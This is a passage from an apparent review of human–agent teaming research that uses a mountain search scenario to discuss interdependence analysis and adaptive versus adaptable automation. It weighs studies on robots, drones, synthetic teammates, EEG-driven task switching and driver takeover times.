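4. Look for useful pairings: a performer who lacks something and a supporter who has it, an unreliable performer and a supporter who can catch errors, or two parties who could both do the work.
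5. For each pairing worth supporting, write down what has to be observable, predictable and directable.
6. Build something that meets those requirements, check whether it has changed any other pairing, and revise the table.

The colours mean different things for performers and supporters:

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the subtask | Could make it more efficient |
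| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do only part of it | Has to help if it is to succeed |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The three requirements in step 5 apply to both the human and the agent. Observable means each can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge. Predictable means each can rely on what the other will do when planning their own actions. Directable means each can influence the other, whether by an order, a suggestion or a warning. Johnson and colleagues want designers to provide only as much of each as the chosen pairing needs, because too much information can also cause problems.

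For the mountain search, three rows might look like this:

| Subtask | Agent performs, operator supports | Operator performs, agent supports | Observable | Predictable | Directable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map where the walker is likely to be | Agent orange: calculates the odds but hasn't heard the family. Operator orange: has to supply their account | Operator orange: can't calculate odds for every slope. Agent orange: has to do so | The starting point and walking speed behind the map | When the agent will redraw the map, and which areas would move up | Operator can change the starting point or rule out an area |
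| Judge a marked shape | Agent yellow: misreads some shapes. Operator yellow: recognises some of those | Operator yellow: misjudges blurred photographs. Agent yellow: can get a sharper one | The photograph, its location and how sure the agent is | Agent asks before the aircraft leaves the area | Operator can dismiss the shape or order a closer look |
| Keep the aircraft apart | Agent green: reacts in time. Operator red: too slow to help | Operator red: not a workable arrangement | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

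Drawing the map is the best task for making the operator and agent depend on each other, because neither can do it alone and an error sends the whole search to the wrong valley. An operator who has to supply the starting point will probably notice if the agent has used the wrong car park. In the last row, messages about the gaps between aircraft would only distract the operator, who can't help. Johnson and colleagues had a similar problem with a remotely operated walking robot. A network delay of at least half a second kept the operator from helping it balance, so the team concentrated on making its walking reliable.

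The colours are judgements, and the method doesn't define how unreliable an agent must be before yellow becomes orange. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) turns them into scores, from 3 for green to 0 for red, and adds them up for each team member. These totals can hide an essential subtask that a team member can't do. A machine that scores 3, 3, 3 and 0 on four essential subtasks gets 9 but can't finish the job, while one that scores 2 on each gets 8 and can.

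Robot builders have kept using the method, mainly to find weak points. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) uses colours to show how well a humanoid robot performs each step of opening a door, and arrows to show which steps depend on others. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) bases its operator interface on the same principles.

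### What happened when a robot picked up a hose

Johnson and colleagues tried the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Operators remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, connect a hose and drive a vehicle. To encourage autonomous robots, DARPA limited the data that teams could send. The team from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), which included several of the paper's authors, accepted the penalty for sending more data so that operator and robot could work together. It placed first of 26 teams with 52 points, and the runner-up scored 39.

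At first the IHMC team automated grasping and lifting the hose with a script, a recorded sequence of actions. The robot couldn't detect whether it had a firm grip, the operator couldn't check once the script was running, and the script often failed. The team then had the script pause between steps and show the next one, but the operator still had to abandon and rewrite the script when something went wrong. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

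The robot used an average of ten scripts in each of the five hose runs, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. In a typical run, the operator paused nine times to check the robot's work and corrected seven actions. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, and the team recovered from all eight. The operator also had a crude control for moving the robot's joints one by one. It accounted for only about 1% of arm commands, but three of the five runs would have failed if a designer had removed it to simplify the screen.

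These results show that an operator who can see and change what a robot is about to do can rescue it from many errors. They are weaker evidence for the method as a whole, because the teams also differed in software and skill. They also don't show that dependence keeps people attentive, since each attempt lasted at most 30 minutes and gave the operator plenty to do.

### Supervising a teammate or having a role beside it

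In one experiment, 24 people each spent four 30-minute trials defending a simulated base with several uncrewed vehicles. In two trials they supervised a teammate, and in the other two they and the teammate had separate roles. The teammate was another person for some participants and an autonomous agent for the rest. Teams did better on every measure of performance when the roles were separate, and workload was lower. Teams with an agent performed about as well as all-human teams but communicated less, and participants trusted human teammates more than agents.

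This is encouraging for designers who want to give the operator a real role, but the benefit may not have come from engagement. Participants with their own role may have spent less time directing someone else, which would also explain the lower workload. And with 24 people split between human and agent teammates, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the two.

In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) varied how much an agent depended on a person. They analysed data from 41 people who worked with four simulated drones to find a safe route for a convoy. In every condition, the drones flew themselves and photographed the people they detected, each of whom needed a label of friend, enemy or neutral. In the manual condition, the participant chose the label alone. In the advice condition, the drone suggested a label. In the consent condition,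 the drone filled in the label, but the participant had to confirm it. In the veto condition, the drone chose and confirmed the label itself, and the participant could check it afterwards.

| Condition | Targets correct | Workload rating | Participants who chose the wrong route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 of 41 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 of 41 |
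| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 of 41 |

Consent and veto led to significantly better labelling and lower workload than the other two conditions, but did not differ significantly from each other. In each mission, the drones missed two targets and, except in the manual condition, mislabelled two others. In the veto condition, participants left the most mislabels uncorrected and found the fewest missed targets. One participant wrote, "I did not like not having any control and just reviewing."

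This fits the idea that people follow an agent's work more closely when the work can't proceed without them. It also qualifies the earlier warning about approving a machine's steps one by one. Participants here could check each label against a photograph, while someone who approves a plan without seeing the evidence for it can only judge whether it sounds reasonable.

The gains were small, however. Out of 26 targets, the drones alone would have found and correctly labelled 22, or about 85%. If Rebensky and colleagues calculated their percentages on the same basis, people in the consent and veto conditions added only about one correct target per mission. There were too few route choices to rank the conditions. Missions lasted five minutes, so people had little time to get bored. Rebensky and colleagues also excluded six people with extreme scores for trust or distrust, who may have been the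 most likely to rely on the drones too much or too little. They measured how many errors people caught but not what people knew about the situation.

Their participants also didn't feel much more like part of a team when the drones did more. Ratings of team coordination stayed between 3.21 and 3.38 on a four-point scale in all four conditions. Changing an agent's authority alone evidently doesn't create teamwork.

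### Who volunteers information

In a long series of experiments at a laboratory in Arizona, three people with different roles fly a simulated uncrewed aircraft and photograph targets. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target. The pilot and the photographer then agree on an altitude and speed that suit the camera, and the photographer tells the others whether the picture was good. Nobody can do the job alone, and information is useless if it arrives after the aircraft has passed the target.

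In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) used a synthetic teammate as the pilot, a program modelled on human memory and thinking. It exchanged text messages with two human teammates. They compared ten such teams with ten that had a novice human pilot and ten whose pilot was an experimenter, who followed a script to ask for information and pass it on at the right moments. Each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) appears to report the same experiment.

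| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Experienced pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Quality of teamwork, rated 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Updates on one's own status | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first and last mission | 5.5 and 5.8 | 14.2 and 7.4 | 17.9 and 12.7 |

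The teams with a synthetic pilot scored about as well overall as those with a novice. This result may overstate how well the synthetic pilot would do in a real crew, because it stopped responding to its teammates in four of its 50 missions and the researchers replaced those scores with statistical estimates.

The last two rows show how the teams shared information. People in good teams tend to "push" information, offering it before anyone asks, so that teammates don't have to "pull" it by asking. Lyons and colleagues report that high-performing human teams ask fewer questions and still get what they need. Teams with a novice pilot moved toward this pattern, with questions falling by about half over the five missions, while teams with a synthetic pilot did not change.

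Cooke and colleagues' figures suggest that these teams simply communicated less overall, although the researchers conclude that the teams requested information more than they volunteered it. The teams volunteered fewer updates than the others, and in the first mission they asked fewer than half as many questions as teams with a novice. They repeated requests slightly more often, perhaps because the first one had gone unanswered.

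Cooke and colleagues tested awareness with "roadblocks," such as a new target that appeared during the mission. The odds of dealing with one were about four times higher for teams with an experienced pilot than for teams with a novice, and about seven times higher than for teams with a synthetic pilot. Teams with a synthetic pilot also did worse than those with a novice, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review, reports that mixed teams score significantly lower on coordinated awareness and attributes this to agents that fail to anticipate what others need. In Cooke and colleagues' experiment, teams with a synthetic pilot did significantly worse only than teams with an experienced pilot.

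The finding about the experienced pilot is more useful to a designer. Teams with one teammate who asked for and gave information at the right time handled surprises much better. The cause isn't certain, because this pilot also flew better and dealing with a roadblock reflects performance as well as awareness. Still, the pilot's script was simple enough for an agent to imitate. For example, an agent could announce each aircraft's next move a minute ahead and ask the operator for the next area before the current one is finished.

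A current language model would probably understand messages that this program could not, since the program needed its teammates to follow a written template. But even an agent with fluent language needs some model of its teammate's job to anticipate what that person will need. An interdependence table can help supply that model.

Studies like these are also hard to combine. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues report in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* that researchers have used most of the simulations in this field only once or twice, and that roles, tasks and ways of communicating vary widely between them. The Arizona simulation has been used more often, so its results are easier to compare with one another, but much of the evidence therefore comes from a single task.

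### Delegating with plays

An operator managing four aircraft can't discuss every turn with the agent, so the two need a quicker way to share a plan. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed using a method from team sports, where a captain calls a play and the players already know their parts.

A play combines a goal, the steps towards it, the vehicles that take part, and the conditions for starting and stopping. It also has settings that the operator can fix or leave to the agent. For the search, a play called "closer look" might send the nearest aircraft to a marked shape, have it descend and circle twice, and then return it to its route. The operator could call the play with one click, or choose a particular aircraft and forbid it to fly below 40 metres. This works only if the operator and agent break the task down in the same way, so that the operator can give instructions at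 any level of detail.

Calling a play can reduce the operator's workload. Suppose ordering a closer look takes five separate commands of six seconds each, and the operator orders 20 an hour. The commands then take ten minutes of each hour. If calling the play takes five seconds and checking its result takes ten, the total falls to five minutes. The saving disappears if the play often needs correcting, because the operator then has to work out what the agent was trying to do before changing it.

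Miller and Parasuraman listed better situation awareness among the benefits of this kind of flexibility, but they presented a design and a prototype and did not test awareness. The flexibility could plausibly improve or reduce it. An operator who chooses a play knows its purpose and has some idea of what should happen next, so they should notice when something unexpected happens. But the agent carries out all the steps, so the operator loses the feedback that comes from doing them. For example, an operator who calls "closer look" may never learn that the aircraft had trouble flying against the wind.

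The IHMC team's scripts resemble plays, and they suggest that what happens after the operator calls a play matters a great deal. When the script ran as a single block, the operator couldn't tell that the robot had failed to grip the hose. When it showed each step in advance and let the operator change it, the operator caught many errors. However, the nine pauses and seven corrections per run used up some of the time that the scripts had saved. A designer could recover some of that time by having a play pause only where the agent can't check its own result, as with the robot's grip.

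### Coordination is work too

Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett distinguish taskwork, which achieves the goal, from teamwork, the extra work of coordinating. Every way of dividing a job creates some teamwork, and they argue that designers should judge a division partly by how much it creates. The search operator's job, as first planned, took about 40 minutes of every hour. If the agent also asked 30 questions an hour and each took 20 seconds to answer, the total would rise to 50 minutes, leaving little time for unexpected events. The actual total would be higher, because the operator would also need time to get back to whatever each question interrupted.

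One dependence can also create others. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a blind person needs a guide dog to find the way, but because the dog leads, the person also needs to be able to tell it where to go. Similarly, an agent that relies on the operator's knowledge of the walker needs a way to ask for it, the operator needs a way to correct a mistaken answer, and someone has to notice when an answer is out of date.

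People may also have to adapt to the machine. Cooke and colleagues gave the synthetic pilot's teammates precise instructions on how to word their messages because the program couldn't follow ordinary language. The teammates had to learn and remember this task, which no one had on the all-human teams.

Teams with tightly connected roles may also cope less well when work arrives unevenly, because a rush of one kind of task can overwhelm the specialist who handles it while colleagues wait. Similarly, a search operator who has to judge every sighting could hold up four aircraft.

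Designers can limit such delays without removing the person. In a system by Terrence Fong that Johnson and colleagues describe, a robot that was unsure about an obstacle sent its operator a picture and asked whether it could drive through. If the operator didn't answer in time, the robot decided for itself. This works when the robot's own choice is safe, such as driving around the obstacle. It works poorly when a wrong choice would have serious consequences, or when the operator is so busy that the robot ends up deciding nearly everything. A designer should therefore record how often questions go unanswered, because if most of them do, the robot doesn't depend on the operator in practice.

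### Whether to call the agent a teammate

Some people object to calling a machine a teammate because the word implies more than a machine can offer. A human teammate notices when a colleague is in trouble, cares about the outcome and can be held responsible for letting the others down. A person who expects the same of a machine may rely on it in situations it cannot handle. Lyons and colleagues, who favour teaming, argue that working closely with a machine can bring out social habits that people evolved for cooperating with one another, which makes the concern plausible.

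An earlier experiment by Cooke and colleagues shows that a description alone can change how people see a teammate. The pilot was human in all 20 teams, but the researchers told the other two members of half the teams that it was a computer. Those members rated the pilot as a better team member and were keener to work with it again, although their teams scored no better. The result is hard to interpret because 90% of them later said they had suspected at some point that the pilot was human, though the researchers themselves considered the question leading. The experiment also tested the word "synthetic" rather than "teammate", so it supports the concern that labels affect people's judgement, but not the specific claim that "teammate" makes them trust a machine too much.

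The usual reply is that "team" describes how the work is organised, not what the machine is like. Verhagen and colleagues count interaction as teamwork when the parties' activities and results depend on each other and the machine can act independently and on its own initiative. Midwood adds that a teammate must be predictable and open to direction as well as capable. By these standards, an impressive, friendly agent is still a poor teammate if people can't correct it.

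*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) strengthens this reply by measuring how cooperative people find an AI separately from how much they see it as part of a team. It draws on a list of eight qualities of a cooperative agent, including reliability, knowing its own limits and signalling possible problems. An agent with these qualities would help people decide when not to trust it, whatever it was called.

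The reply answers the objection to designing for teamwork but not the objection to the word "teammate", because an operator who hears it is unlikely to know the technical definition. In practice, designers can easily design for teamwork without using the word. They can use interdependence analysis to plan the work, then give the agent a plain name on the operator's screen, such as "route planner", along with a clear statement of what it cannot do.

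## Moving tasks between human and agent during the work

A division of work that suits one part of the mountain search may not suit another, because the image software marks far more shapes over some areas than others. A designer can therefore let tasks move between operator and agent during the search. Either the system decides when they move (adaptive automation) or the human does (adaptable automation).

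Designers move tasks to the agent to relieve an overloaded operator, and back to the operator to keep an idle one involved. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* combines these purposes into the single aim of keeping the operator's workload within a suitable range. A design that serves one purpose can easily defeat the other, so it helps to know which one an experiment tested.

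### What moves, when and who decides

A designer has to choose what moves, what triggers the move, who decides and how long the new arrangement lasts. A whole task can move, but moving one stage may be enough. If sightings pile up, the agent could start sorting them by likelihood while the operator still judges each one. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) point out that a system can also adapt without moving any work, for example by showing a stressed person less detail or using sound instead of the screen. These changes seem safer because they don't create confusion about who is responsible for what.

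The usual triggers have different strengths:

| Trigger | Example in the search | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | For ten minutes in each hour, the operator searches one aircraft's photographs without the software | Simple, and the operator knows when it will happen | Ignores what is going on |
| Event | The agent judges sightings while the operator is on the phone to the ground team | Easy to explain and to fit into existing procedures | Designers have to foresee the events, which reveal little about how the operator is coping |
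| Performance | The agent takes over sightings when the operator needs more than two minutes for each | Responds to the person | Responds only after the trouble has started |
| Body signals | The agent gives the operator a task when brain activity suggests low engagement | Works even when the person is doing nothing visible | Signals are noisy and hard to interpret |
| Model of the operator | The agent predicts from the open sightings and calls that the operator will soon be overloaded | Can act before the trouble starts | Only as good as the model |

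An event trigger is easiest to justify when a person has no time to act. The National Academies cite a system in US Air Force fighters that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It has reportedly saved several lives, though it may make pilots more complacent.

Although performance is what the designer ultimately cares about, Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, would rather not use it as the only trigger. They would combine information about the pilot's performance and state with information about the aircraft. They argue that fighter pilots are in the cockpit to deal with the unexpected, so nobody can specify in advance what efficient flying looks like at every moment.

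Poor performance also doesn't show whether a task should move to the agent or to the operator. An operator who takes three minutes over each sighting may have too many to handle or may be half asleep. If the agent takes over whenever the operator is slow, it helps the overloaded operator but leaves the sleepy one with even less to do.

The choice of trigger also depends on how much work will move. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu tested two triggers, performance and heart rate, and moved either a whole function or part of it. People made fewer errors when functions could move, but the effect of the trigger depended on how much of the function moved.

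### Ten minutes of manual work

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) provides the best-known evidence that a period of manual work restores attention. Participants worked on a flight simulation for three 30-minute sessions. They kept a target on track and managed fuel by hand while automation handled the engines. They also had to notice when that automation failed.

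In one group, everyone got the engine task back from the automation for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. Parasuraman and colleagues call this "model-based" allocation, although for the participants the task simply came back at a fixed time. In another group, people got the task back at the same point only if their detection of failures had fallen below a set standard. In the comparison groups, the automation handled the engine task throughout.

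All the groups were poor at detecting the automation's failures during their first 40 minutes with it. Two groups then did the engine task manually for ten minutes before the automation took over again for the remaining 40 minutes. After that manual period, both groups detected significantly more of its failures.

This is encouraging for designers because the manual period took up only a ninth of the total time, and its benefit carried over into later automated work. The simple schedule also helped, which suggests that a designer may not need a complex trigger. However, monitoring was poor in every group, so the performance rule may have returned the task to most people anyway. If so, the experiment was a weak comparison of the two triggers.

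The experiment doesn't show why the manual spell helped. Participants may have refreshed their sense of how the engines normally behave, or they may have started to expect failures. Expectation seems to matter. In an experiment by Bailey and colleagues, people caught 91% of an automated system's failures when it failed often and 80% when it failed less often. It's also possible that any change of duties would have made participants more alert. The comparison groups had no such change, so the results can't rule this out.

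If any change is enough, the search operator could swap one job for another. If practice matters, the operator has to do the agent's usual work, such as searching raw photographs. Having the operator do the agent's work is the safer choice because it should help under any of these explanations.

### How much to automate, and for how long

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied the degree and schedule of automation together. According to *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, which apparently describes the same experiment, 30 people controlled a fast-changing simulation and also watched a gauge. Low, intermediate or high automation alternated with manual control and was on for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Comparison trials used either no automation or full automation throughout.

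The degree of automation mainly affected how well people did the main task and how aware they were of the situation. People performed best with a low degree, where the computer only carried out their choices. They were more aware of the situation with an intermediate degree, but this neither improved performance nor reduced workload. The schedule mainly affected how demanding people found the main task and how well they watched the gauge. They watched it better when automation was on for longer.

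The two benefits also weren't additive. The longest automated schedule was the best overall, but the degree of automation that gave the best performance did not do so under that schedule. A designer therefore can't choose the degree and the schedule separately and expect the full benefit of both.

Automation improved monitoring here, while manual work improved it in the experiment with the ten-minute spell, because the monitoring tasks differed. The gauge was a separate job, and automating the main task freed attention for it. In the earlier experiment, people had to monitor the automation itself. Manual spells may therefore help an operator catch the agent's failures, while automation may help the operator notice other things. The results also suggest that a designer who wants to improve awareness should first reconsider the degree of automation, because the schedule had little effect on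 awareness.

Periods of automation can be much shorter than ten minutes. Scallen and colleagues had six experienced pilots manage fuel, watch gauges and track a target in a simulator. The tracking switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Pilots tracked more accurately when control switched every 15 seconds than when it switched every 60 seconds. They also tended to report more effort and time pressure with the most frequent switching, although with only six pilots this difference was just short of statistically significant.

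The benefit may have come from rest rather than engagement. In the first 15 seconds after taking over, pilots tracked about equally well on all three schedules. Errors built up later in the longer manual spells, but the 15-second spells ended before that could happen. Three of the five pilots who completed a questionnaire also said that they couldn't track at their best immediately after taking over. Scallen and colleagues conclude that very short cycles are disruptive, which fits the pilots' comments better than their scores.

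Rapid switching can also pass a task back and forth repeatedly. Suppose the agent takes over the sightings whenever six are waiting and returns them when there are fewer. It judges one, which leaves five, so the operator gets the job back. Then another sighting arrives and the agent takes over again. To prevent this, Scallen and colleagues recommend a minimum time between changes in who does a task. Separate thresholds for taking over and returning the job would also help. For example, the agent could take over when eight sightings are waiting and return the job when three are left, with at least five minutes between changes. A designer would have to exempt emergencies from the minimum time.

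### A loop driven by brain signals

A system can also switch tasks using the EEG engagement index, the ratio of faster to slower brain rhythms. The result is a closed loop, because each switch affects the signal that triggers the next one. With negative feedback, it works much like a thermostat:

1. Record the person's EEG before the session and calculate their average index as a baseline.
2. During the task, keep recalculating the index.
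3. If the index is below the baseline, give the person the task.
4. If it is above the baseline, automate the task.

The aim is to keep engagement near the baseline. Earlier versions, including Freeman's, responded to whether the engagement index was rising or falling. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) point out in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* that these versions would take a task away from a person whose engagement was very low but had just started to rise.

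Freeman also compared negative feedback with the reverse rule, positive feedback. Average tracking error was about 8% lower with negative feedback (11.07) than with positive feedback (12.03), but technical problems left performance data for only 18 of the 36 participants. The comparison is also weak because positive feedback takes work away from people who are already becoming disengaged, so negative feedback may look good only because the alternative was harmful.

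A yoked control group gives a better comparison. Each yoked participant gets the same switches at the same moments as a partner whose EEG triggers them, but the yoked participant's own EEG has no effect. Suppose Anna's EEG engagement index falls in the fourth minute and the system gives her the tracking task. Ben, who is yoked to Anna, gets the task then too, even if he is fully engaged. If people like Anna do better than people like Ben, the benefit comes from matching the switches to the person's state. If both groups do equally well, the matching adds nothing, and switching on a timer would work as well as using EEG.

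Prinzel and colleagues used this design with 36 participants, split equally among a loop group, a yoked group and a third group that had the same number of switches, but at random times. Participants tracked a target and counted high-pitched tones in two 16-minute trials, one with each kind of feedback.

| Average over both trials | Loop | Yoked | Random switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 8.55 | 11.06 | 10.45 |
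| Workload rating | 63.7 | 88.0 | 88.5 |

Both measures were lowest when the loop group worked with negative feedback. The other groups switched just as often, so this is the best evidence here that the timing of switches matters.

However, the workload gap is surprisingly large for people doing the same tasks. Under negative feedback, the system switched about 69 times in 16 minutes, or once every 14 seconds, while the index covered the previous 20 seconds. Many switches must therefore have been based partly on brain activity from before the last switch, which makes such a precise match to people's needs harder to explain. Prinzel and colleagues also had no group with a fixed division of work and did not test awareness, so the experiment doesn't show that the loop keeps people better informed than a fixed division would.

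Bailey and colleagues found much less difference between their loop and yoked groups, which had 40 students in total. The students did a tracking task, managed fuel and watched for failures of an automated monitoring system. The groups did not differ significantly in tracking, fuel management, failure detection or workload. At the end of each 15-minute trial, the screen went blank and the students reported the values on five displays. The loop group got 68% right and the yoked group 61%, which was also not a significant difference.

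The students had also filled in a questionnaire that measures how prone people are to complacency from their attitudes to everyday automated devices. The more complacency-prone half got 55% of the display values right, compared with 73% for the other half. This gap appeared in the yoked group but not in the loop group, so Bailey and colleagues suggest that the loop protects the awareness of people who trust automation too readily.

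That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The complacency-prone students in the yoked group did significantly worse than the less complacent students in either group. But to show a benefit, the study would have to compare complacency-prone students in the loop group with those in the yoked group, and Bailey and colleagues report no significant difference between them. Each of these subgroups had only about nine students. The questions also tested only what the students had perceived, not whether they understood it.

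Bailey and colleagues note that some earlier benefits came from comparisons with positive feedback. This could explain Freeman's result but not that of Prinzel and colleagues, who also had a yoked group. Other differences between the experiments might matter too. Bailey's students had more tasks, so automating one may have made less difference, and their baseline was measured while they practised the tasks instead of while they sat still.

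Even with a reliable index, the loop would assign more work to someone who had given up on a hopeless task. A designer who wants to keep a search operator involved would do better to start with scheduled periods of manual control, which need no sensors and have at least comparable evidence to support them.

### Letting the person decide

In their second experiment, with another 40 students, Bailey and colleagues replaced the EEG with a key on the keyboard. Half the students could press the key to automate the tracking for ten seconds, as often as they liked. Each of the others was paired with one of these students and got automation at the same moments. The students who controlled the automation rated their workload at 73 out of 100, compared with 61 for their partners, and managed fuel significantly worse.

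The burden seems to have come from deciding when to use automation. Most of the students who could choose had it on only about 7% of the time, or roughly six presses in a 15-minute trial. Their yoked partners had just as little automation but rated their workload about as low as the loop group in the first experiment, which averaged 59. Students who pressed the key more often also tracked worse and reported more workload. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to distraction, but struggling students may have pressed it more.

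In *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, Calhoun (2022) reviewed the research and favoured letting the human, rather than the system, decide when tasks move. According to the National Academies' summary of the review, the few studies that compared the two approaches generally found that adaptable automation, in which the human decides, was better for workload, performance and user preference. One likely reason is that people who decide when a task moves can prepare for it.

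Jessica Johnson's *Teaming With Technology* (2025) describes experiments by Sauer and colleagues with similar results. Under high stress, people who controlled the automation themselves were more confident and worked more actively. Automation that responded to people's performance sometimes made them more tired and anxious.

The length of the automated period may explain much of the disagreement. If deciding to automate takes three seconds of attention, it uses up 30% of the time gained in a ten-second period but only 0.5% in a ten-minute one. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a longer period, or one whose length people could choose, might have worked better. Human choice will probably also look better when compared with a system that takes over after every mistake, which can feel like a reprimand, than with an EEG loop, which requires no action from the person. Nobody seems to have tested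 this explanation by varying both the trigger and the length of the automated period.

People also differ in how well they manage the choice and how much help they want. In *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018) examined how people's ability to control their attention affects which level of automation they prefer. They propose using such differences to fit the automation to its user.

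Letting the operator decide when to move tasks is least dependable when the operator most needs a change. The National Academies warn that an overloaded operator may be too busy to hand over a task. An operator who is drifting off may not notice. Many people also stay with manual control even when they could use help, as most of Bailey's students did.

A mixture of both approaches therefore seems best for the search. The National Academies report that Miller and colleagues also recommend considering a mixture. The operator could hand the agent a batch of sightings for as long as necessary. When the queue grows, the agent could offer to take some, and the operator would decide. Periods of manual work could start at set times, since a bored operator is unlikely to ask for them. The agent would act without asking only when there was no time to ask, such as when two aircraft were about to collide.

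### What 35 studies show together

Johnson also combined 35 studies published since 2000 in a meta-analysis. It reports Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. The last column below shows, for each value, the share of people without task switching who would do worse than the average person with it, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread.

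| Outcome | Average g | 95% confidence interval | Share outdone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 64% |
| Safety measures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 62% |
| Workload (positive means lower) | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 69% |

These benefits are modest to moderate, and the confidence intervals for performance and safety come close to zero. The results can't show whether the system or the human should decide when to switch, because Johnson counts both kinds of switching as adaptive automation.

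The studies also compared switching with different conditions, some with a fixed degree of automation and others with manual work. Almost any automation can make work easier than doing everything by hand, so some of the reduction in workload may come from the automation itself rather than from moving tasks. A designer choosing between a fixed and a changing division of work would need separate results for the studies that used fixed automation as the comparison.

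The safety result combines detecting critical events, recovering from failures and maintaining situation awareness. A system could improve one of these and worsen another, and the average would not show it. The paper gives no separate figure for situation awareness.

The results are also hard to check. Johnson doesn't list the 35 studies or give the statistics that show how much their results varied. An average of 0.35 could come from a small benefit in nearly every study, or from large benefits in some and harm in others. Johnson reports that triggers based on the person's state worked best and those based on performance worst, but gives no figures for this ranking.

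The discussion also describes at least one study differently from the original paper. Johnson suggests that Kaber and Endsley's participants monitored better because automation freed them "at opportune moments", but in that experiment the automation ran for fixed shares of the time, regardless of what the person needed. The reference list also confuses the 2004 paper with *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, from 1999. The overall direction is plausible, since several individual experiments also found benefits, but a designer shouldn't rely on the exact numbers.

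### How switching goes wrong

When tasks move between human and agent, people also have to keep track of who is doing what. Mode confusion occurs when they get this wrong. Suppose the agent has been judging sightings during a busy period and returns the job while the operator is on the phone. The operator thinks the agent is still doing it, so a photograph of the walker waits on the screen for eight minutes. This mistake would be much less likely with a fixed division of work.

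The agent's screen should always show who has each task and why it last moved. Johnson reports that this kind of transparency helped people trust automation appropriately, and that in one study a simple display helped them use a decision aid better. When there is time, the agent should also keep a task until the operator accepts it, because the operator may not see a message that the task has moved.

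Even a switch that the operator notices can come at a bad time. Prinzel and colleagues cite Earl Wiener's observation that automation is often "clumsy", demanding attention when people are busiest. In the experiment by Scallen and colleagues, pilots tended to manage fuel worse just after taking over a difficult tracking task, so a switch in one task may harm performance on another. A search agent could reduce this problem by waiting until the operator has finished with the current sighting. It could also keep doing some of the operator's other work for the first minute after a switch.

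Switches that people don't understand or want can also frustrate them. Johnson describes operators who worried about the system taking over whenever they faltered, and users who wondered whether an automated system that kept changing modes was broken. Scallen and colleagues warn that pilots may turn the system off if the switches annoy them enough. Someone who makes a small mistake may be able to correct it themselves, so some newer systems take over only when performance drops and workload is also high. This should prevent many unnecessary switches.

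Johnson recommends letting people quickly overrule any transfer of a task. This makes sense when the agent is taking work away, but when the agent is giving work back to keep the operator involved, a bored operator could decline every time and go back to watching the screen. A reasonable compromise would be to let the operator postpone a period of manual work by a few minutes when something urgent comes up, but not cancel it.

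## Bringing a disengaged person back into control

Scheduled manual work can keep an operator involved. But a car maker that lets drivers read on the motorway has accepted that their awareness will be low, as has a plant manager who gives the reactor operator paperwork. According to the National Academies, people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their vision. Most failures of a reliable agent are like this, so the design has to rebuild the person's awareness during the takeover.

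A takeover has five steps: noticing that something needs attention, looking in the right place, understanding the problem, deciding what to do and acting. The reactor operator has to hear the alarm, turn to the console, trace the rising temperature to the pump, choose between starting the backup pump and stopping the batch, and then do it. A louder alarm speeds up only the first step. If the operator spends three of the four available minutes working out what is wrong, the designer should look for ways to shorten that step.

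### How long the steps take

Most measurements of these steps come from driving simulators. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 on a simulated motorway. The car drove itself at 120 km/h until it reached a situation it could not handle, then gave an audible warning and showed a red steering wheel. The most distracted drivers were playing Tetris on a tablet when the warning sounded.

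| Step | What the experimenters recorded | Time by which 90% of the most distracted drivers had done it | Distance covered at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look | First glance at the road | 3–4 seconds | 100–133 metres |
| Get ready to act | Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds | 200–233 metres |
| Take control | Automation switched off | 7–8 seconds | 233–267 metres |
| Begin to understand | First glances at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 seconds | 400–500 metres |

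These figures suggest that many drivers took control before they had checked what was behind them or how fast they were going. Some of that delay is normal, since people who had been driving by hand also took a while to make these checks, but the distracted drivers were up to five seconds slower. A glance at a mirror suggests only that someone is gathering information, so full understanding may have taken longer.

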